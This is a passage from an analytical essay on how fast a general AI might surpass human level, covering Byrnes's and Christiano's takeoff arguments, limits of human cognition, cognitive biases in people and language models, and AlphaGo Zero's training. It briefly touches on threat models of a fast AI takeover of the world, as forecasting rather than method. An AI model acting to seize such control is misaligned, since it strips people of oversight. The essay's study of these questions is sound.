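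Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, which Chollet disputes. But Byrnes thinks his argument holds even if he is wrong about the cortex, because the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes concludes that there must be a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that researchers now make up for its absence with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

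Critics ask why nobody has already found something so valuable. Byrnes concedes that people rarely miss a very profitable breakthrough for years. But they sometimes do, as with wheels on suitcases, and a mathematical proof can be hard to find even if it is short.

He thinks language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but that human knowledge also limits what they can learn this way. A brain-like AI, in his view, would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess, so it would look unimpressive for a long time while researchers solved most of the problems. He thinks any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would also have kept it from doing anything impressive, so once it did something impressive, few obstacles would remain.

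He guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of further research, spread over zero to two years. By his account, *AI 2027*, which forecasts that language models will lead to superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. At the low end of his estimates, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps within the same week. He expects a run from random weights to the level of a human adult to take a couple of weeks, so people could miss the human stage if they did not test the system partway through.

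Byrnes means superhuman learning ability more than superhuman competence. He says that his superintelligence would not know everything when training ended. If its training included nothing about cryptocurrency, it might be unable to answer a question about it. It would then spend a day reading and experimenting, after which it would understand the subject better than any human expert. It resembles Sutskever's eager 15-year-old in this respect, except that it would already know a great deal and would learn in days what would take the teenager months or years.

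Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, had already given the best-known argument against such a leap. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first, and that AI will already transform the world. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss, he argues that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much for an AI that would only transform it.

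Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse version often exists but has little effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost sustain one. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of new abilities. It does show that this is possible, but it is one case, produced by a process that worked very differently from a company, and we can't infer from it how likely the same thing is in AI. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

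Byrnes considers whether his own view counts machine advantages twice, a version of Christiano's argument. Developers could use scale, speed and copying before they reached human level, to make up for whatever their systems lacked. Byrnes replies that something still has to make progress slow, so the ingredients can't all be easy to get. He argues that anyone who expects gradual progress has to name a bottleneck that lets a system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one.

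Commenters on his essay offered some candidates. One was that the brain's algorithm might consist of about 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works by small steps, each of which must be useful when it appears, so a system with only some of the innovations should already work to some extent. It might be general but very expensive, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes answered that a system with parts missing would do nothing that language models cannot already do, so nobody would find it impressive until it was nearly complete. That would follow if the parts are useless separately, but then it is hard to see how evolution could have assembled them one at a time.

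Another commenter named efficiency as the bottleneck. To match top experts, the first version of a new algorithm might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and reducing that would take years. The commenter pointed out that programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill in chess and Go, and estimated from AlphaZero's results that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

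The same commenter also described a training run that fits Byrnes's picture better. A version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor at Go, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to slightly above the best between about the fifteenth and fortieth hours of training. The commenter warned that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast. Even so, the history of Go supports both sides. Researchers took years to get programs through the human range because they had to find better methods and faster machines, but once they had them, one system went through most of the professional range in about a day.

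How long a general AI would stay near human level may therefore depend on how much computing power the first one uses. Byrnes expects that a single gaming graphics card could train it, and that researchers would probably use about ten of the best chips. Getting 300 times as much computation would take 3,000 chips, which a large company could provide at once. The commenter who named efficiency expects developers to build the first general AI earlier and less efficiently, using the largest cluster they have, so they would have no spare hardware to add. If the power of the largest clusters grew fourfold each year, an increase of 30 to 300 times would take about two and a half to four years, unless better algorithms arrived first.

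## Do the limits of the human mind show that human level is easy to exceed?

How long an AI would stay near human level depends partly on how hard that level is to beat. A machine might catch up with people and then stall if they are close to the best that any mind could be, but if biology keeps human abilities low, a machine without a body might overtake them very soon after catching up. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured several limits on human thought, and some are surprisingly low.

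### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Its contents fade after about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. The simplest way to measure its size is to read someone a list and ask them to repeat it. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, found that people can repeat about seven items, such as digits. When people hear one tone at a time and have to identify its pitch, they start making mistakes if there are more than six or seven possible pitches. Miller suspected that the similarity between these two limits was only a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

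People stretch this limit by grouping items into familiar units, or chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who recognises each group. In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit at four chunks, give or take one. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* explains that this figure applies when experimenters minimise the help people get from grouping and long-term memory. The number also varies with the material. People can recall around eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours or one or two shaded cubes. Most current theories trace the limit to attention, but *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a continuing dispute about how to define and measure attention.

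People are similarly limited when they imagine how events will unfold. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and other experts make decisions, found that their mental simulations tend to involve around three causes and six steps. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, retells Klein's example of a professor who used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. His prediction was fairly accurate, although unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government closed fewer factories than it had promised. Less expert people could name only two of the three factors and had no simulation.

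Computer models can track thousands of variables, so this limit looks easy to exceed, but how much a machine would gain by exceeding it depends on the problem. The professor did well with three variables because much of his expertise lay in knowing which three to pick. A machine that could track a thousand would have a large advantage on problems where many causes matter about equally, and a much smaller one where a few causes dominate.

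Klein suspected that working memory sets the limit on mental simulation. More memory chips would not necessarily let a computer escape this limit because, as Sotala points out, working memory is not the same thing as RAM. Adding RAM to a computer that was simulating a human brain would not give the simulated person a larger working memory. Differences in people's working memory may come from how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which could depend on how the brain's network is organised. If so, working memory is more a matter of software than of hardware. Writing has given people unlimited storage, which helps a great deal with long multiplication and record-keeping, but they still have to work out how the things they have written down relate to each other.

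Knowledge also lets people do more with the same working memory. Children who already play one instrument learn another faster, partly because they can read music without thinking about it, which leaves more attention for the new instrument. A person can fill four working memory slots with whole ideas, while a machine with a hundred slots but little knowledge would have to fill them with single digits.

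### Slow neurons and ten bits a second

Nerve cells are much slower than computer chips. A nerve cell firing 200 times a second takes five milliseconds per step, so a person who recognises a face in half a second can have used at most about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once.

Human behaviour is slow too. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person's information throughput is about 10 bits a second, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, which is ten letters a second at five letters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only what changes the outcome, so it includes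 which key the typist presses but not how hard. The rate is about the same for typing, movement, perception and memory.

The senses gather about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times the 10 bits a second that the brain processes. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained this gap, or why the brain needs billions of neurons to process so little.

This limit is the easiest of all to exceed, but exceeding it is little evidence of intelligence. A good YouTube stream carries roughly 8 million bits a second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, and the cable that carries it isn't intelligent. A language model that writes 450 words a minute produces nearly 40 bits a second by the measure used for typists, whether or not the text is any good, because that measure covers only how fast people carry out their choices.

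The low figure can also be read as a sign that people use information efficiently. Someone who handled 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day over 70 years would process about 15 billion bits, or less than two gigabytes, yet people have done science and run countries at that rate. A machine with far higher throughput might still make much worse use of each bit.

### Where biology stopped

Some of what limits the brain has nothing to do with whether more intelligence would be useful. Sotala lists several such constraints:

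- A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits the size of the brain.
- Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which the body has to get from food.
- Signals travel slowly along nerves, so distant parts of a larger brain would take longer to communicate.
- As the number of neurons grows, connections between them take up an increasing share of the brain's volume and leave less room for computation.
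- Ion channels, the tiny gates in a nerve cell's membrane that produce its signals, are unreliable.

None of these limits applies to a computer in the same form. Wiring and heat constrain computers too, but at a very different size.

Sotala expects the benefits of greater intelligence to diminish sharply at some level, but he sees no obvious reason why that should be the level at which human biology stopped. A biological limit such as the width of the pelvis is unlikely to coincide with the point where better thinking stops being useful. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence*. He suggests that people are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, because our ancestors started one as soon as they were able to.

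The two levels aren't quite independent, though the argument from coincidence assumes they are. Evolution favors a larger brain only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra piece of brain uses four units of food, and that successive pieces bring in ten, seven, five and three. Evolution would add three pieces and stop, because the fourth would use more food than it brought in. The stopping point therefore depends partly on how useful intelligence is. If the fourth piece had brought in twenty units, a wider pelvis might have evolved to allow for the larger brain.

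But the tradeoff is different for a machine. If a machine could add the fourth piece for only one unit, the piece would still be worth adding. Evolution also selected only for what helped people survive and raise children, mostly as foragers, and proving theorems would have helped very little with that. So useful intelligence still seems likely to extend well beyond the human level. We can't tell how far from this argument, since the fifth piece might be worth two units or almost nothing.

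It also doesn't show that going further would be easy. Sotala cites Yudkowsky's point that selection can change brain size quickly, so if a bigger brain were enough, getting from chimpanzee to human intelligence would probably have taken much less time. Better brain designs seem to have been necessary too. Yudkowsky also argues that because the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, large gains in ability do not always require exponentially more hardware. But a developer with plenty of hardware could still be stuck for a long time without the right design.

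### Gains among the most able people

If intelligence stopped being useful near the top of the human range, the most able people would achieve no more than other able people. Data from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth can test this. The study has followed over 5,000 exceptionally talented people, whom researchers identified between 1972 and 1997. Most were identified at about 13 with a test designed for university applicants, because an ordinary school test would have been too easy to tell them apart. Sotala reports the following results from papers by Wai and colleagues (2005) and Lubinski and Benbow (2006), which compare people within the top 1 percent.

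| Group | Earned a doctorate | Gained tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | – | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

People in the highest quarter were about seven times as likely to get tenure at a leading university as those in the lowest, and twice as likely to have a patent. The top 1 in 10,000 were five times as likely to have a patent as the lowest quarter. This is good evidence that differences in ability still matter among people who are already clever. But ability doesn't guarantee success, since 81 percent of the top 1 in 10,000 had no patent.

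Part of the difference may have other causes. A child with a very high score may get better teachers and more encouragement, or may come from a family that would have helped whatever the score. Tenure is also a competition for a fixed number of posts, so universities would not appoint more professors if everyone became twice as able. The tenure figures therefore reflect the advantage of being ahead of rivals more than the value of ability itself. This affects the patent figures less, though inventors also race each other.

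We also can't infer much about minds outside the human range from a correlation among humans. The people in the study all had brains of roughly the same size, speed and structure. The results make it unlikely that returns to intelligence fall to zero just below the level of the best humans, and it would be a little surprising if they did so just above it. But we can't use these results to estimate the returns for a mind that is ten times as fast or has a different structure.

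### Limits to prediction

Some critics doubt that a much more intelligent mind could do much more, because the world is too unpredictable. Sotala quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued in 2016 that small errors in a prediction accumulate as it reaches further into the future, until uncertainty dominates and more computing power no longer helps. Lawrence concluded that limits on prediction also limit how intelligently anything can act. Sotala attributes a similar argument to Anderson (2010).

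Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *L*. If the error at the start is *e*, the forecast remains useful for 2 × log₂(*L*/*e*) days. Halving the initial error gains only two days, and making the measurements a thousand times as precise gains about twenty. To forecast each day's weather for next year, a superintelligence would need measurements far more precise than anyone could make, however well it reasoned.

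Sotala agrees that such limits exist and that no AI could plan for every possibility, but he argues that people may be nowhere near the limits. His evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. Scores ranged from 0 for perfect predictions to 2 for the worst possible, with 0.5 for random guessing. After a year, the best group, called superforecasters, scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the rest. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day predicting, so Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than the others.

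Superforecasters are human, so their success shows that ordinary forecasters can improve, but not that the best ones can. Teams that shared information did better than individuals with similar training, by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year, so at least some individuals did worse than was possible with the same public information. A machine that could follow several lines of inquiry at once might achieve some of that gain. Perhaps it could achieve more, because people on a team have to read the same material separately and can share it only as fast as they write.

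Prediction also depends on the available theory and instruments. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a good theory. A planner doesn't have to foresee everything, either. Strong chess players can't work out a winning game from the first move, but they respond to each position better than weaker players. Superforecasters showed no ability to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Sotala notes that they could forecast the consequences of such an event, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

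Some tasks still limit how well any system can perform. Forecasts of world politics are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead and fall towards chance at three to five years. If no method can do better than chance, no machine can be superhuman at that task, just as none can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. On Sotala's evidence, such tasks limit some abilities, but the limit is not generally at the human level.

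### A higher ceiling and a first model

Even a very high limit on what a technology can achieve would not determine how well its first version performs. Karl Benz's first motor car, patented in 1886, could reach about 16 kilometres an hour, which is slower than a galloping horse. Engines do not have the limits of muscle, and cars eventually became much faster than horses. Electronic calculators, however, were better than people at long multiplication as soon as they worked.

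People are bad at long multiplication because they work slowly and lose track of digits, and a calculator does neither. To predict the same advantage for a general AI, we would have to assume that slowness and a small working memory are also the main things that hold people back in science, business or politics, and that the AI had no worse weaknesses of its own. An AI could have none of the limits in this section and still be a worse economist than Klein's professor if it could hold ten thousand facts in working memory but was poor at picking out the few that mattered.

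Sotala imagines an AI that has already reached roughly human level, and he does not claim that it would start above people. It could improve very fast if it needed only larger simulations and more lines of thought running at once, but if it needed an idea that its makers had not needed to build it, it would have to wait until somebody found one. In an early draft of his paper, Sotala concluded that a takeover within days or weeks was plausible. He cut that sentence from the revised version, where he says the speed depends on how quickly better algorithms and hardware become available.

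## What do human biases show about general intelligence?

People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and most of them make certain errors in the same direction. Psychologists call these errors cognitive biases. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in a large group's average, but a bias remains. Slow nerves and a small working memory limit how much people can think about, but they don't explain why people still give wrong answers when they have plenty of time and all the information they need.

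### Anchors, engineers and Linda

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced several biases to heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that replace a hard calculation with an easier judgement. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25 percent, and the group that got 65 gave 45 percent. Tversky and Kahneman call this anchoring, because people start from an initial number and adjust it too little. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

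People also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. School students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, starting with 1 × 2 × 3, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

In another experiment, subjects read short descriptions of people and estimated the chance that each was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half the subjects believed the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half believed the reverse. The first half's odds should therefore have been about 5.4 times as high for every description (70/30 divided by 30/70), but both halves gave almost the same answers. One description contained no clue to the man's profession, and both halves put the chance that he was an engineer at 50 percent. Without any description,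 subjects correctly answered 70 or 30 percent, depending on which mix they believed.

The best-known example is about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the feminist bank teller. That answer must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. More generally, P(A and B) is never greater than P(A).

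Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to notice this.

| Version of the question | Who answered | Made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
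| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |
| Rank a patient's likely symptoms | 103 doctors | 91% on average |

The doctors made the error in their own field. For example, they tended to rank "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than partial paralysis in a woman with a blood clot in her lung. Of the 62 doctors the researchers asked afterwards, 60 had understood that a patient with one listed symptom could also have others.

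Some psychologists blame the wording of the Linda problem more than people's reasoning. In conversation, "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" can suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. The rating version was meant to rule this out, since it makes sense to rate two statements even when one includes the other. But Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make far fewer errors when asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities. So the size of the bias depends heavily on how the question is asked, but according to *CogBias* (2026), decades of replication have confirmed the main biases.

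### Experts, formulas and forecasters

Experience does not always help. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas usually did at least as well. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled a much larger set of studies and found the same general pattern, although in many of them the experts and the formula did about equally well. Such a formula may have only a handful of inputs. Part of its advantage is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts, while an expert may be tired or give too much weight to a striking detail.

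The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent about 15 years comparing experts' forecasts of political and economic events with what happened. Sotala quotes Kahneman and Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied firefighters, as saying that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the experts. They point out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that could have been female, and that nobody could have forecast how the twentieth century would have gone in that case.

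Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, the contest in which superforecasters did much better than the other volunteers. Barbara Mellers and colleagues described its methods in 2014. The questions covered much shorter periods than those in Tetlock's earlier study, so the two results are compatible. Most of the best forecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, but Sotala reports that they beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified data. Bill Flack, one of these forecasters, had to judge whether investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He started by asking what it would take for each answer, yes or no, to be true. The project's best method of combining people's forecasts was on the right side of 50 percent for 86 percent of its daily forecasts.

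The organisers selected the best forecasters based on their results, so the forecasters' success partly reflects unusual talent. Even so, "human-level judgement" covers a wide range, and an AI could be better than the average political commentator but much worse than Flack.

### A low bar, or a warning?

Most people fail some questions that one line of probability theory can settle, and a short formula can match a clinician's judgement. These findings may make it seem that human performance is easy to beat, and that a new general AI should soon have better judgement than we do.

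That would follow if the AI lacked these errors and had no others that were equally bad, and if the errors were a large part of what holds people back. Researchers designed the Linda problem to produce a mistake, and the doctors who failed the medical version presumably treated most of their patients competently. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that heuristics are generally quite useful. Formulas have been better than people at some kinds of judgement since the 1950s, but this is also weak evidence about general AI, because a formula that predicts parole violations can do nothing else.

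One could also conclude the opposite, that general intelligence does not bring sound judgement with it, so a new general AI might have poor judgement too. Human history gives this some support. People had general intelligence for tens of thousands of years before mathematicians used it to work out the basic theory of probability in the seventeenth century, and most students still find the theory unnatural.

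Humans are only one example of general intelligence, so their biases show only that a general mind can have poor judgement. To expect the same of a new AI, we need reason to think that the causes of human errors would also affect it. The AI might have learned the errors from us, for instance, or they might come from limits on computing power that every mind shares. If they come from some accident of human evolution, a machine could easily be general without them.

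Knowing a rule does not guarantee using it. Tversky and Kahneman found in interviews that people without statistical training generally accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract but did not see that it settled the question about Linda. In one version, they showed 58 students the correct argument alongside the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, and 65 percent found the argument from resemblance more convincing. It is easy to write a program that applies the rule to two labelled events, but much harder to build a system that recognizes during an ordinary conversation that the rule applies.

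### Shortcuts that save computation

In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths described a more sympathetic view of human error, which they call resource-rational analysis. They look for the way of thinking that gives the best results once the time and computing power it uses are counted against it. The usual standard is the conclusion a reasoner would reach with unlimited amounts of both. Under Lieder and Griffiths's standard, many biases look like a sensible use of a limited brain.

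Anchoring is a good example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody's first guess is 32 units too low and each moment of thought halves the remaining error. The first moment removes 16 units of error, the next 8, and later ones 4, 2 and 1. If a moment of thought is worthwhile only when it removes more than three units of error, it makes sense to stop after three moments, with an answer 4 units too low. Somebody who started 32 units too high would stop 4 units too high. Both answers are biased towards the first guess, but the accuracy gained by thinking longer would not have been worth the extra thought.

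If each moment of thought used a hundredth of the resources, ten moments would be worthwhile, and the remaining error would be about 0.03 units. A machine that used very few resources to compute might therefore use the same shortcut as a person and show almost none of the bias.

No machine could avoid shortcuts completely. To reason exactly about 30 yes-or-no facts that might all affect each other, a system would have to consider 2³⁰ combinations, over a billion. With 300 facts, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Every practical system has to ignore most possibilities, so it will sometimes ignore one that matters. But different tasks are hard for computers than for people. Multiplying eight numbers in five seconds is hard for a student but trivial for a computer, so the computer has no reason to anchor on the first few steps.

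It is less clear how many human biases this approach can explain. If people stop adjusting because further thought isn't worth the effort, paying them for accuracy should make them adjust further, but in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment it did not. The payments may have been too small, or people may not have known that they had stopped too early. The Linda problem is also hard to explain this way, since it takes very little effort to see that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. A defender could say that resemblance is usually a good guide to probability and that checking the logical structure of every remark would be wasteful. This is plausible, but someone could excuse almost any error in the same way.

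### Testing language models

Language models are the most general AI systems so far, and researchers have given them many of the same problems. Kraishan (2026) recounts in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* that Binz and Schulz found several human-like errors in GPT-3, a model from 2020. In 2023, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that intuitive biases in earlier GPT models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. But famous problems such as Linda's appear in many books and web pages, usually with the answer, so a model could learn to answer them correctly without reasoning any better on other problems.

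Later studies still found biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show amplified biases when making moral decisions. Another study that Kraishan cites, by Knipper and colleagues, tested many models for eight biases and found biased behaviour in 18 to 57 percent of cases.

Kraishan tested seven models from four developers in 12,350 trials. The trials used 30 invented management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision came in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature that tends to sway people. In the neutral version of an anchoring problem, for example, the model might have to decide what share of a budget to allocate. In the other version, it might first have to judge whether the share should be more than 74 percent. Scores range from −1 to +1. A positive score means the feature moved the model in the direction it moves people,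 a negative score means it moved the model in the opposite direction, and zero means it made no difference.

All seven models showed anchoring, with an average score of +0.16, or a shift of about one and a half options on an eleven-option scale. In framing, people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. The models also reacted to the wording, but in the opposite direction, with an average score of −0.34. Four of the six biases were reversed in every model, but because there were only five problems for each bias, Kraishan considers the reversal reliable only for framing.

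A model that overreacts against a human bias is still biased, because its answer depends on something that should not matter. Kraishan warns that anyone who checks only for human-like framing errors would wrongly conclude that these models are unaffected by framing. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether the models judged the same problems better or worse than people would. Newer models were also available by the time the paper appeared. Still, the results fit poorly with the expectation that a general system will either share our errors or have none.

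### Where a model's biases come from

A language model could be biased because of the human text it learns from, its post-training, or a lack of computation for each answer.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that uses examples of instructions and good responses. They took two small open models, OLMo and T5, and trained copies of each on either its own instruction data or the other model's. They repeated the training with different random settings and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. But the groups were loose. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03.

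Pretraining seems to have set the direction of some biases without making them visible. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero before instruction tuning. After each was tuned on its usual data, T5 scored +0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions were still biased in the same direction as before. So developers who tested only the pretrained models would have found almost no bias, and might have blamed the instruction data for a tendency that was already there.

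OLMo and T5 also have different designs, so their differences may not come from the text they were trained on. But the same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are much more alike. All four models are old and small by current standards, and developers now use far more post-training, which could have a larger effect.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models copy people. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024, about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They also said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices aren't evidence that people like Tenits, since anyone would take the larger amount. But the models favoured Tenits in their own choices, and they favoured Tanas when the examples had larger amounts of Tanas instead.

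The models also copied small groups as readily as large ones. Yechiam and Tarabeih described to the models an experiment in which people either avoided or sought out bets that might lose money. The models shifted towards whichever behaviour they had read about, and it made almost no difference whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43. Tversky and Kahneman had found that people also neglect sample size. They asked students whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60 percent of the babies born were boys. The small hospital would, because small samples vary more, but only 21 of 95 students chose it, and 53 thought the two would be about equal.

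In another experiment, the models read research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Without any reading, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After the summary of a paper that reported a figure of 1.96 for people, its figure rose to 1.79, even though the paper treats loss aversion as a bias. With a paper that reported 1.07, its figure was 1.04. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on biases could make models more biased. But they had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that behaved like the people in the paper may have been following instructions. The currency experiments are better evidence of copying, because the models were asked for their own preferences, but the models copied less when it would cost them money.

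Post-training could explain why some biases are reversed. Developers reward models for answers that people rate as sensible, and Kraishan suggests that this may make a model overcorrect and show the opposite bias. Similarly, someone who has often heard that people fear losses too much might start taking bad bets. The experiment did not test Kraishan's hypothesis.

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Kraishan varied how much they could write to test whether more computation reduces bias. If models were biased because they stopped thinking too early, like the person in the anchoring example, more reasoning should have made them less biased, but it did not reliably do so in any model. A one-line instruction to restate every number in the question slightly reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, though the result fell just short of statistical significance.

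The range of reasoning lengths was narrow, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens when it could have used 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 regardless of the limit. Much longer reasoning might still help. Computation could also be limited during training. A network of fixed size can't store everything in its training data, so it may learn shortcuts that no amount of later reasoning corrects.

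On this evidence, a general AI trained on human writing would probably begin with some biases, including a few that people don't have. Silver's planned superlearner would learn everything from its own experience, so it would have no human writing to copy. It would still need shortcuts, and it would learn the ones that worked in its training environment, whether or not they worked elsewhere. Tests like the Linda problem, which psychologists designed to expose human shortcuts, might not reveal the superlearner's.

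## How quickly could a new system learn what it lacks?

A general AI that started out ignorant might stay that way for anywhere from an afternoon to twenty years. How long depends partly on how well it learns and partly on what it has to learn, because the time people take to discover a mistake varies by field, from seconds in some to so long in others that they may never discover it.

### What practice requires

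Years of experience do not make everyone an expert. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. In his list, which Sotala reproduces, weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges do well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stock brokers do badly. A weather forecaster repeatedly makes the same kind of prediction from the same kind of evidence and soon finds out whether it was right. An intelligence analyst may get a different problem each time and never learn the answer.

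Kahneman had studied experts' errors and Klein their successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that people develop reliable intuition only if their field has stable regularities and they get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting are fairly regular, while individual stock prices are hardly regular at all. A field can also be regular but uncertain, as in poker, where a good player loses many hands but still wins more than a bad one over time.

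Practice seems to matter most where events are most predictable. In *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (2016), Macnamara et al. summarise their earlier analysis of 157 results from over 11,000 people. Deliberate practice accounted for 26 percent of the differences in performance in games, 21 percent in music, 18 percent in sports, 4 percent in education and less than 1 percent in professions. Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) gives the overall figure as about 12 percent.

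These percentages describe differences between people, most of whom have practised, so they do not mean that a surgeon could skip training. Some of the unexplained variation also comes from errors in measuring practice. But people clearly learn at very different speeds. Some chess masters have done slightly more than 3,000 hours of deliberate practice and others more than 23,000. A machine that needed less practice than the quickest master would only extend a range that is already wide.

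The same conditions apply to a machine, because no learner can find regularities in a field that has none. But a machine could avoid some of the wait for feedback. A parole officer may wait years to see how a few hundred decisions turn out, while a machine could read the files of every prisoner released in the past forty years, including records of what happened to them afterwards.

### From random moves to the best player

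The fastest known rise from no skill to superhuman skill happened in board games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program given the rules of Go but no human games. It began by playing random moves against itself.

AlphaGo Zero used a neural network that took a board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move in training, the program tried out 1,600 continuations, concentrating on those the network rated as promising. This search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. After each game, the program adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the actual winner more closely. The adjusted network improved later searches, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

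After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner and greedily captured stones. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of territory and influence. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind stopped the run after three days and 4.9 million games, and AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised AI chips to play the match, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had won 60 games out of 60 against leading professionals.
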